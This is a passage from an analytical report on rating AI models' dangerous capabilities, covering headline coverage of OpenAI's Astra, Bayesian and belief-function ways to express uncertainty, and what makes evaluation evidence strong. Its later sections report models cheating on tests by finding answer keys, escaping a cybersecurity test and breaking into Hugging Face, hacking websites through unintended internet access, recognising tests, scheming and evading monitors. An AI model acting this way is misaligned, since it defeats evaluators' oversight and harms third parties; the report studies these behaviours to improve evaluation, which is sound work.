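News outlets differed in how much of the August doubt they put in their headlines. The doubt remained in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026), Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls* (2026) and Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*. The Help Net Security article also reported that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical.

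Two headlines left out the qualification that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical cybersecurity threshold. Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026) included those words only in the summary. iClarified's *OpenAI's Astra Model Hits 'Critical' Cybersecurity Threshold, Prompting Safety Pause* (2026) went further, since "hits" contradicts its own summary, which correctly reports that OpenAI could not rule this out. That headline was wrong on 8 August but would have been right on 1 September, so anyone who had believed it would have seen nothing new in the September announcement.

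By September the doubt had mostly gone, but Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* introduced a different confusion, between capability and risk. It first reported, correctly, that Astra had reached a capability threshold, but a few lines later it wrote that Astra "represents a 'critical' cybersecurity risk" and that no model had posed such a risk before. Risk also depends on safeguards, and OpenAI was about to release Astra because it thought its safeguards were good enough. Axios noted that in August Astra only "could" have met the threshold. It mentioned the two previously unknown flaws that Astra had found, but not the new benchmark or the expert-led attacks that had helped change "could" to "does".

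The coverage of ChatGPT agent a year earlier had a similar gap between headline and text. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) began with the weaker claim that the model "might" raise the risk.

### Why the companies didn't wait for proof

Anthropic said it protected Opus 4 early because it wanted the safeguards ready before a model needed them and expected to improve them by using them. It added that determining whether a model has crossed a threshold takes longer as the model gets closer to it. A company that waited for a clear answer would therefore have to delay the release or leave the model less protected when the danger was most plausible.

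An OpenAI researcher quoted by Fortune (2025) conceded that nobody could be sure whether ChatGPT agent would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive protections. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for rating the model High without definitive evidence and called this kind of precaution essential.

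One drawback of acting early is that filters that block nearly all biology questions also stop students and medical researchers. OpenAI likewise warned that Astra's safety checks could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the ASL-3 protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold. Customers who know that a restriction is provisional have reason to ask when the tests will finish, but they can't tell from a label such as "High" that the tests are unfinished.

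The case for early safeguards is strong when a mistake could kill thousands of people, and a company can introduce them without implying that it has found the capability. OpenAI did this in one sentence in its August statement about Astra.

### Too high or too low?

Critics have found reasons to think that such labels overstate danger and that they understate it. In *ChatGPT Agent*, ailabwatch observed that the agent performed much like earlier OpenAI models such as o3, which the company had not rated High. OpenAI may have overrated the agent or underrated o3, or the models may have been about equally capable and the company had become less willing to accept the same doubt. A separate score for evidence would have made it easier to tell these explanations apart.

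Reassuring ratings can also claim more than the evidence supports. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research, with access to some unpublished material, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This finding does not show that the risk was high, since a poorly supported conclusion can still be true.

Mowshowitz similarly agreed with Anthropic's August rating of "low" for misalignment but doubted much of the reasoning behind it. Anthropic relied partly on its monitoring to catch seriously misaligned models. Mowshowitz pointed out that in one set of tests its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and that the company noticed only when it reviewed its records.

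He also doubts that the thresholds will bind anyone. He expects the company to rewrite a threshold or find another way to ignore it if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act as though a model had crossed it if the model is obviously dangerous but technically below it. On this view, a label would mostly reflect how worried the company is, and readers could not safely infer the model's capability or the strength of the evidence from it.

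## Can a single probability do the work of both scores?

If companies published probabilities instead of labels such as "High", they might not need a second score. This objection comes from Bayesians, who treat a probability as a degree of belief and revise it as evidence arrives.

A Bayesian assessor would give each capability level its own probability. For Model C, whose few tests pointed to level 5, the assessor might assign 40 percent to level 5 and 15 percent to each of the four lower levels. For Model D, after months of tests, the assessor would assign almost 100 percent to level 2. The spread of probabilities already shows the doubt about Model C, so a separate confidence score would only repeat it.

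Decision-makers can also use the probabilities directly, by calculating the expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose that unprotected models at levels 1 to 5 would cause losses of 0, 1, 5, 20 and 100 units. Model C's expected loss is 0.15 × (0 + 1 + 5 + 20) + 0.4 × 100 = 43.9, and Model D's is 1, although discounting gave both models a score of 2.0.

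In *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (2013, dating from 1987), Pearl argues that ordinary probability theory can already express how confident we are in a probability. He compares an everyday coin with one that a crooked gambler made in his basement. The gambler's coin has an 80 percent chance of being fair, a 10 percent chance of landing heads 60 percent of the time, and a 10 percent chance of landing heads 40 percent of the time. Both coins have a 50 percent chance of heads on the next toss. But news about how the gambler made his coin could move that estimate to 40 or 60 percent, while hardly anything we are likely to learn would move the estimate for the everyday coin. Writing down these possibilities therefore also records how far to trust the 50 percent. *Higher Order Probabilities* (2013) similarly concludes that an ordinary joint distribution over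 several uncertain things can always replace probabilities about probabilities.

### Two models at 30 percent

The objection holds for a full list of possibilities like Pearl's, but not for a single number. Suppose two more invented systems, Models F and G, each have a 0.3 chance of being above a capability threshold. Safeguards cost 10 units and work perfectly, and releasing a dangerous model without them causes a loss of 40. The expected loss from releasing each model without safeguards is 0.3 × 40 = 12, so the company should add safeguards to both, and to any other model whose probability is above 10/40, or 0.25.

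Now suppose the company can buy one more test for 2 units. Nobody has tested Model G, and the test would show for certain whether it is above the threshold. Model F has already had every available test, including this one. The remaining doubt about Model F concerns something no test covers, such as what people might do with tools that don't exist yet.

If the company tests Model G, there is a 0.3 chance that it will find a danger and pay 10 for safeguards, and a 0.7 chance that it can safely do without them. Including 2 for the test, the expected cost is 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 5, half the cost of adding safeguards without testing. For Model F, the same test would raise the cost from 10 to 12.

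Real tests make mistakes. If the test caught 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flagged 10 percent of safe ones, it would flag Model G with a probability of 0.27 + 0.07 = 0.34 and miss a real danger with a probability of 0.03. The expected cost would be 2 + 0.34 × 10 + 0.03 × 40 = 6.6, so the test would still be worth buying. If it caught only 60 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flagged 40 percent of safe ones, the expected cost would be 11.4, and the company would do better to skip the test and add the safeguards.

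A probability of 0.3 is enough to choose between safeguards and no safeguards, but not to decide whether to test. A distribution over capability levels isn't enough to decide that either, because Models F and G could have the same distribution. The company also needs to know how likely each test result would be at each level. With that information, a Bayesian can do all of these calculations without a second score. The officials at the National War College responded to the same difference when analysts told them whether an estimate could still change.

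Pearl discusses a medical case of this kind from the statistician David Spiegelhalter. A patient arrives at a specialist clinic where 10 percent of patients have stomach cancer. After many questions, the doctor may still put the chance of cancer at 10 percent but will be readier to examine the patient's stomach, because further questions would hardly change the estimate. Pearl then imagines a patient who refuses to answer. The doctor can't learn anything more by asking, yet the 10 percent is no better founded than it was at the start. Outsiders would be in the same position if Model G's developer refused to let them test it.

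### Keynes and the weight of evidence

In 1921, the economist John Maynard Keynes drew a related distinction between the probability of a conclusion and the weight of the evidence behind it, in a chapter reprinted in *The Collected Writings of John Maynard Keynes*. New evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. Keynes was not sure that weight had much practical importance, and he saw no clear principle for deciding when to stop collecting evidence. The Model G example suggests one, which is to stop when the next test would cost more than it is expected to save.

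Model A solved 60 of 100 tasks, and Model B solved 3 of 5. If an assessor starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, a standard formula adds one success and one failure to each record. Model A's chance of solving the next task is then 61/102, or 60 percent, and Model B's is 4/7, or 57 percent. One more failure would lower Model A's figure to 59 percent and Model B's to 50. One more success would leave Model A's at 60 percent and raise Model B's to about 63. Model A's figure changes less because it is based on more tasks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes this resistance to change, called resilience, as one way for Bayesians to represent the weight of evidence without a second score.

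### Ellsberg's urn

Many people seem to care about the weight of evidence even when they cannot learn more. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes choices that reasonable people make deliberately and consistently, although no set of probabilities can explain them.

In the best-known example, an urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. People first choose between a prize for drawing red and the same prize for drawing blue. Many choose red, which has a known chance of one third. They then choose between a prize for "red or yellow" and one for "blue or yellow". Many now choose "blue or yellow", which has a known chance of two thirds.

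The first choice implies that red is more probable than blue. Yellow wins in both bets in the second pair, so the second choice implies that blue is more probable than red, which contradicts the first. The usual explanation is that people dislike ambiguity, meaning unknown odds. Someone with the same dislike might want stricter safeguards for Model G than for Model F even if no further test were possible.

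Bayesians have several replies. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggest that people suspect a trick, because in ordinary life someone who offers a bet often knows more about the odds. This suspicion makes sense for danger ratings too, since a developer chooses the tests and knows more about its model than outsiders do. But an outsider who suspects that the tests were flattering can raise the probability of danger without a second score. Some experiments also suggest that Ellsberg's pattern is rarer than people used to think. Weatherson argues that Keynesian uncertainty has economic effects only in combination with something else, such as missing markets or irrational behaviour.

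The Bayesian account is also incomplete, because resilience doesn't explain why anyone would prefer known odds in a single bet. The choices people make in Ellsberg's problem are good evidence that many people want to know how well founded a probability is, but much weaker evidence that this knowledge should change a final decision when nobody can learn anything more.

### A probability for an untested model

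A Bayesian must give some probability even for Model E, which nobody has tested. The philosopher Adam Elga gives an example of how hard this can be. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and an onlooker must say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste.

Treating all possibilities as equally likely doesn't solve the problem, because the answer depends on how testers describe the possibilities. Suppose they know only that Model E would need between 1 and 10 hours to finish a task. If every length of time is equally likely, the chance that it needs less than 2 hours is 1/9, or 11 percent. But testers could just as well describe this range as 0.1 to 1 task per hour. If every speed is equally likely, the same chance is 5/9, or 56 percent. The probability for an untested model may therefore depend mostly on this kind of choice,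 which readers won't see unless the company explains it.

Some philosophers prefer a range of probabilities to a single one. They would give a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads, and a coin they know nothing about a range from 0 to 100 percent. This separates ignorance from known odds, but the width of the range isn't a reliable measure of the amount of evidence, because two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other can also leave us with a wide range.

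### Belief and plausibility

Dempster–Shafer theory uses two numbers instead of a single probability. Belief measures how strongly the evidence supports a claim. Plausibility is 1 minus the support for the opposite claim. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) recommends using both in discussions of AI catastrophe.

Lohn imagines a die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden faces. The belief that a roll will show a star is 1/6, because we know of only one star. The plausibility is 4/6, because all three hidden faces could also have stars. The gap between the two comes from ignorance about the hidden faces. Someone who assumed that the hidden faces were like the visible ones would put the probability at 1/3.

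Lohn writes such judgments as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Danger ratings could use the same format. An untested model would be rated [0, 0, 1], and a model that showed little ability in thorough tests might be rated [0, 0.95, 0.05].

Lohn applies the triplets to a survey in which worried forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.25 and sceptics put it at 0.001. He shows that the 0.25 could come from either [0.25, 0.75, 0] or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. The first triplet describes people who think they know the odds, and the plausibility of a catastrophe is then 0.25. The second describes people who know almost nothing, and the plausibility is 0.997. The worried group and the sceptics could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, and differ only in how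 they divide the rest between evidence against it and ignorance.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on how Lohn gets a probability from a triplet. He divides the first number by the sum of the first two, which for the second triplet gives 0.001/0.004 = 0.25. This ignores the third number, which is 99.6 percent of that triplet's total. In a footnote he compares ignorance to a starting probability of one half, but splitting the 0.996 equally between the two outcomes would give 0.499, not 0.25.

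Another method, from Pearl's *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990), multiplies a person's starting odds by the ratio of the two plausibilities. For the second triplet, the ratio is 0.997/0.999, or 0.998. Someone who started at 50 percent would end at 49.95 percent, and someone who started at 1 percent would stay at about 1 percent. With so little evidence, the result depends almost entirely on the starting assumption. A policymaker given only the 0.25 might think the forecasters had learned something.

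### Two experts and five answers

Lohn also shows how to combine the views of two experts who are 15 and 20 percent certain of a catastrophe. The result depends on what they think about the remaining 85 and 80 percent. If they assign all of it to no catastrophe, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0].

Multiplying the experts' numbers gives a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 to agreement on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 to agreement on no catastrophe. The remaining weight, 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29, is conflict. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance and gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and divides the other two weights by 1 − 0.29 = 0.71, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0].

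If the experts are ignorant about the rest, there is no conflict and both rules give [0.32, 0, 0.68]. Lohn also considers an analyst who treats each expert as only 30 percent reliable, and so multiplies each expert's certainties by 0.3 and counts everything else as ignorance.

| What the remaining 85 and 80 percent mean | Rule | Belief in catastrophe | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
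| no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| ignorance | either | 0.32 | 1 |
| no catastrophe, but each expert is 30 percent reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| no catastrophe, but each expert is 30 percent reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

These results are correct, although the paper's appendix misprints a few of the inputs. The choice of rule matters a lot when the experts claim no ignorance and hardly at all when they admit a lot of it. Their answer about the remaining percentage matters even more, since it can change the belief from 0.042 to 0.32. An analyst who was told only "15 percent" and "20 percent" would have to guess what the experts meant.

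Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. When experts have read the same articles, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which works somewhat like an average. For the first pair of triplets, it gives about 0.17, four times the result of Dempster's rule.

Lohn acknowledges that no rule is always best and that some give paradoxical results. He also concedes that experts would still be trying to quantify the unknowable, and that they have had more practice with probabilities. His advice, which doesn't depend on any of the rules, is that policymakers should keep asking for a probability, and should also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it.

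### Pearl's case against belief functions

Lohn quotes Pearl's remark that belief and plausibility "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". In the same abstract, Pearl adds that the available methods can't use this richness to support sensible decisions.

His main criticism is that belief measures the probability that the evidence proves a claim, whereas people who have to act usually want the probability that the claim is true. An engineer repairing a circuit wants to know how likely it is that a part is faulty, not how likely it is that nothing else could explain the problem.

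In Pearl's example, one of three prisoners has been found guilty, and each has a one in three chance of being that man. Prisoner 1 asks the jailer to name one of the other two who is innocent, and the jailer names prisoner 2. If prisoner 1 is guilty, the jailer could have named either of the others, and nobody knows how he would choose. The probability that prisoner 1 is guilty could therefore be anything from zero to one half. Dempster's rule nevertheless sets both belief and plausibility at exactly one half, which implies that no ignorance remains.

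The rule would also have given one half if the jailer had named prisoner 3. Belief in prisoner 1's guilt therefore rises from one third to one half whatever the jailer answers, so imagining the conversation should have been enough to raise it. Pearl warns that anyone who acts on such beliefs will waste resources on useless information. A developer could make the same mistake by paying for another test of Model F.

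Pearl's *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"* reports that all the defenders of the theory who replied acknowledged problems in using it to make decisions. One proposed converting beliefs into ordinary probabilities before acting. Pearl asked why anyone should keep the extra detail until then if it must eventually be discarded. Strat (1990), in *Decision Analysis Using Belief Functions*, also noted that the theory had no formal procedure for making decisions and needed an extra assumption to supply one.

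Pearl did see a use for belief functions in interpreting what people say. Someone who says "I think it's true, but I'm only 20 percent sure" expects listeners to become more inclined to believe the claim. Pearl translates the remark as multiplying the odds by 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25, so a listener who started at 50 percent should move to about 56 percent. A listener who took the 20 percent as the probability would lower their estimate instead. A reader would make the same mistake by taking the CIA's "low confidence" in a laboratory origin to mean that the agency doubted it.

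### When bad data look like safety

Even a correctly calculated probability can make poor evidence look reassuring. Satellite operators calculate the chance that two objects in orbit will collide, using position estimates that come from imperfect tracking data. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) examines probability dilution, in which worse data, beyond a certain point, make the calculated chance of a collision smaller. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference*, a 2016 paper on the same problem, calls this paradoxical, because the operators know less but appear more certain that the satellite is safe.

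The effect occurs because a collision requires the objects to be within a few metres of each other. As the data get worse, the probability spreads over a larger area and less of it falls on that small target. If the uncertainty about the distance is ten times the combined size of the objects, the calculated chance of a collision can never exceed 0.5 percent. Operators will then be at least 99.5 percent confident that there will be no collision, even when the satellites are heading straight for each other. According to Balch and colleagues, uncertainty this large is normal.

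Acting on small probabilities helps only up to a point. A team at NASA treats any collision probability above 0.044 percent as high risk. When the uncertainty is ten times the objects' combined size, this rule flags 91 percent of head-on collisions. It flags 65 percent at twenty times and none above about 34 times.

Balch and colleagues prove that the problem is general. Whenever someone uses an ordinary continuous probability distribution to estimate a fixed quantity, some false statements will almost always get a high probability. The proof takes an interval around the true value so small that it gets hardly any probability. The false statement that the true value lies outside the interval therefore gets nearly all the probability. If Model A's true success rate were exactly 60 percent, an assessor would be almost certain that it was not between 59.99 and 60.01 percent. That mistake would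 be harmless, and Balch and colleagues accept that the theorem matters only when people care about the false statement.

Poor data don't push the probability of passing a simple capability threshold towards zero, as they can with a satellite, because "above 50 percent" covers half of all possible success rates. But a threat model with several stages can have the same problem. Suppose a model is dangerous only if it can help with all five stages of making a weapon. Assessors who know nothing about its abilities might give each stage a 50 percent chance and treat the stages as independent. The chance that the model is dangerous would then be 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. If they divided the same work into ten stages, it would be about 0.1 percent, although they had learned nothing more about the model. A careful Bayesian would object that the stages aren't independent because the skills are related,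 but a reader who saw only "3 percent" couldn't tell whether the assessors had assumed independence.

For satellites, Balch and colleagues recommend drawing a region around each object that very probably contains it, and moving a satellite whenever its region overlaps another object's. With regions of 99.9 percent confidence, this rule keeps the long-run collision rate below 0.23 percent, provided the tracking errors follow a bell curve and have no hidden bias. An overlap means only that the data don't exclude a collision, so it resembles a "cannot rule out" finding. If there is time, operators should first collect more data, which shrinks the regions and may make the manoeuvre unnecessary.

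Balch and colleagues think the theorem counts against the Bayesian view, but don't expect it to end the debate. A Bayesian could reply that most close passes with poor tracking do end safely, and that the mistake is treating a low probability as a reason to stop tracking.

### What a full distribution would leave out

Much of the case against merged scores applies only when readers see a single number. If companies published a probability for every capability level, readers could tell Model C from Model D and would no longer mistake a better understanding of a model for an increase in its danger. Answering other questions would still require information beyond these probabilities.

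| What a reader may want to know | One probability | Probabilities for every level | Full model, with starting assumptions and likely test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the model probably above the threshold? | yes | yes | yes |
| How likely are the worst levels? | no | yes | yes |
| Would another test be worth its cost? | no | no | yes |
| How much of the estimate comes from tests, and how much from assumptions? | no | no | yes |

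The full model contains the answer to every question in the table, so Pearl is right that a second score is unnecessary in principle. But that model would be long, and few readers could check it. A second score would summarize the information in the last two rows.

The Bayesian objection does limit what the second score should be used for. If a company has to make a final decision today and trusts both figures of 0.3, it has no reason to protect Models F and G differently. But most decisions about AI models aren't final, which is why the evidence should be reported separately. A company with a 30 percent estimate should add the safeguards and keep them if all available tests have been done, but it should run the test first if the model hasn't been tested yet.

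## What makes evidence about a dangerous capability strong or weak?

If a model completes a dangerous task once, without leaked answers, shortcuts or human help, it can do that task. If it fails, it may still be able to do the task, because the test may not have brought the ability out. A company therefore needs much less evidence to claim that a model has a capability than to claim that the model lacks it, so an evidence score should grade the two claims separately.

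A short run of failures leaves a lot of doubt about whether a model can do a task. A model that succeeds 45 percent of the time would still fail five attempts in a row in about one test out of 20. For 100 failures in a row to be that likely, its success rate could be no higher than about 3 percent. These figures account for bad luck but not for poor tools or a model that didn't try.

Successes are also limited evidence, because they show that a model can do something but not how often. If Model B's three successes were clean, it can sometimes find the fault in a failed laboratory procedure. Five attempts are too few to show that it does so reliably, but an attacker who can easily check each answer may not need reliability.

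Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, describe a similar asymmetry in models that behave differently when they are tested. If a test shows that a model "can do X", that finding still holds when the model behaves differently in real use, but a finding that it stays below a threshold may not. In their example, a model schemes in 5 percent of test runs, below a limit of 10 percent. If testing suppresses the behaviour by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25 percent. A model that hides a skill during tests could likewise exceed a capability threshold while scoring below it.

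### Successes that prove less than they seem to

Testers have to check that a model succeeded without cheating. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) analysed cybersecurity tests and found that every model tried to cheat in some of them. One model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test systems, and set off a security alert.

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had cheated on BrowseComp, a benchmark for web research. The model guessed from the oddly specific questions that it was taking this benchmark, then found the answer key and used it. The correct answers it got this way were therefore poor evidence that it could have done the research.

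Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish this from contamination, where the answers were already in the training data, as OpenAI suspected with one of Astra's benchmarks. Contamination weakens the evidence from successes but slightly strengthens the evidence from failures, because a model that fails despite having seen the answers is more likely to lack the skill.

Cheating can also be evidence of a capability that the test wasn't measuring. CSIS recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a cybersecurity test through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get information that helped them cheat. The break-in was strong evidence that they could hack, even though their scores on that test would have been worthless.

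### Failures for want of time and tools

A model may fail a test because its budget of tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes, is too small. AISI tested seven models on two simulated cyberattacks, one with 32 steps and one with seven. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the model needed no special skill to get this improvement.

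Tests with small token budgets underestimate models most on long tasks. According to The Decoder, AISI found that an AI agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a human expert a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. A limit of 10 million tokens would therefore stop most models partway through a week-long task, however skilled they were. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a low limit can make progress look slower than it is.

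Extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running an attack to see if it succeeds. But on a benchmark of medical tasks, every model reached its best score within the standard token budget. A failure is better evidence of a real limit if scores had stopped rising before the budget ran out, so testers should report both the budget and how scores changed as token use increased.

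The strength of the evidence also depends on the tools and prompting used in testing. Research cited by AISI indicates that better elicitation can improve a model as much as training it with five to 20 times more computing power.

### Models that recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The models were shown 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which kind each one was. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the older ones from the same company.

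Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it. Anthropic looked for unprompted recognition in a model's internal activity. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs of it in about 26 percent of problems from a coding benchmark and 16 percent of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1 percent of real conversations.

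Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research found that a model acted covertly more often when they suppressed its reasoning about being in a test, and less often when they added such reasoning. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test.

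To hide a capability, a model would have to recognise the test, choose to do badly and avoid detection. Astra showed that avoiding detection is possible when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors in tests. Developers may be able to counter this by adjusting a model's internal activity. Hua and colleagues did this to a model they had trained to behave differently in tests, and it then behaved in a test as it did with real users. Outside testers can't do this unless the developer gives them access to the model's internals.

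Running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average score cannot show whether a model behaves differently in tests than in real use. Suppose the average covers equal numbers of tests and real uses. A model that always does a task in tests and never in real use then has the same average as one that does it half the time in both.

### Benchmarks that have become too easy

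A benchmark is saturated when strong models get nearly everything right. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had scored close to 100 percent on AISI's cybersecurity tests and were beginning to exceed what the tests could measure. A score that high is good evidence that a model can do the tasks in the test, but it doesn't show how much more the model can do.

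Saturation has also removed an easy way for companies to rule out danger, which was to point out that their models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). But high scores don't show that a model is dangerous, because answering questions is only a proxy for laboratory work. A model may answer well without being much help in the laboratory.

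### A trial in a real laboratory

The best evidence on this gap comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026), which reports a randomised trial run in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Of these, 77 had access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

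Participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many participants finished the three core tasks. The table compares their results with virology benchmark results from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which tested other novices with and without models.

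| Task | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| virology questions, average score | 27.7% | 5.1% |
| all three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| growing cells, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The models made a large difference to the written answers but no clear difference to the completion of the core tasks. Evidence about written plans falls between these two kinds in strength. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus, but they did not have to carry it out.

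Too few people finished in Hong and colleagues' study to show that the models were useless. The 95 percent interval for the ratio of the model group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. With the low rate they saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all five tasks afterwards, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with models also tended to get further through the individual steps.

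The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, and weak evidence against a modest one.

Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap between benchmarks and laboratory work. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask and may miss a wrong answer. Participants may also not have used the models to their full potential. For example, 40 percent of those with models never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

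Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models had often given bad advice. Many people had assumed that the novices lacked tacit knowledge, the skill that comes only from hands-on practice. One laboratory task began with planning that participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having chosen the right materials, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate for the hands-on part could have been as high as 41 percent (12 of 29) rather than 21 percent (12 of 56). Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

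Trials like this are too slow to run before every release. METR's post, by a researcher who helped run the trial, notes that companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to some leading biology benchmarks. The post suggests running one about every six months to check whether faster tests can be trusted. Improving those faster tests may help in the meantime. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data, because benchmarks based on published charts and images may miss the ambiguity of everyday work.

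### Putting a number on a safety case

A company that claims a model lacks a capability usually has to combine several kinds of evidence. It can do this in a safety case, a structured argument in which evidence supports smaller claims and those claims support a main one. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tried to calculate how confident a reader should be in such an argument. It used Assurance 2.0, a method in which assessors check the logic before they calculate probabilities. Critics also look for "defeaters", specific reasons to doubt the argument.

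Barrett and colleagues started from an existing template for arguing that a model cannot cause serious harm through cyberattacks. They calculated probabilities for only a small part of it, the claim that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. To meet that deadline, monitoring must detect the attack within a day, staff must update the safety case within five days, and the developer must take the model offline within one more day.

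For illustration, they gave these three claims probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, and assigned probabilities to four supporting assumptions. Multiplying all seven gave an overall confidence of about 0.2. A more cautious method subtracts the sum of the doubts about each component from 1. The result was negative, so they rounded it up to 0.

For the overall probability to reach 95 percent, each of the seven components would need a probability of about 99.3 percent, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. With 20 components, each would need about 99.7 percent. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such figures, especially for claims about the future.

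The calculation also assumes that the components are independent, although several may depend on the same staff and budget. A more thorough argument can get a lower score, because each new claim adds some doubt.

Barrett and colleagues still recommend the method, because looking for doubts improves the argument even if the final number is unreliable. They also want critics from outside the company and common guidelines for assessing confidence. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they propose having several language models act as a panel of experts. That would make the process more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, since similar models may make the same mistakes.

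### Separate scales for level and evidence

AgentStripes, Naik and colleagues' scheme for rating AI agents, uses categories instead of probabilities. It rates each safeguard or other feature as 0 (absent), 1 (basic), 2 (adequate) or 3 (strong), and it has a code for each level of evidence.

| Code | Source of the evidence | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | none; nobody could assess the feature | 0 |
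| E1 | documentation | 0.50 |
| E2 | code or configuration | 0.70 |
| E3 | the developer's own test runs | 0.85 |
| E4 | published tests that anyone can rerun | 0.95 |
| E5a | the assessor's own test runs | 1.00 |
| E5b | tests independent of both developer and assessor | 1.00 |

If the documentation describes a strong safeguard but nobody has seen it working, the safeguard is rated 3 at E1. Readers can tell that the safeguard would be good if it existed as described.

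The overall score loses this distinction because it divides each rating by 3 and multiplies the result by the credit for its evidence. A strong safeguard known only from documentation gets 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is higher than the 2/3 × 0.7 = 0.47 for an adequate safeguard found in the code, even though the evidence for the strong one is weaker. Naik and colleagues chose the credits by judgment and have not calibrated them, so they publish the separate ratings and evidence codes next to the score.

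A rating handles missing evidence better if a requirement that an agent fails lowers its level, but one that nobody could check produces a range of possible levels. In a trial of this approach, 12 of the 30 agents got no definite level because the judges had not seen the necessary files.

Irregular, which also tested Astra, has a method for determining the capability level, the other half of a two-part rating. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes how testers run several tasks at each level of difficulty, repeat each task and plot the success rates. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which success falls to a set rate, such as 10 percent.

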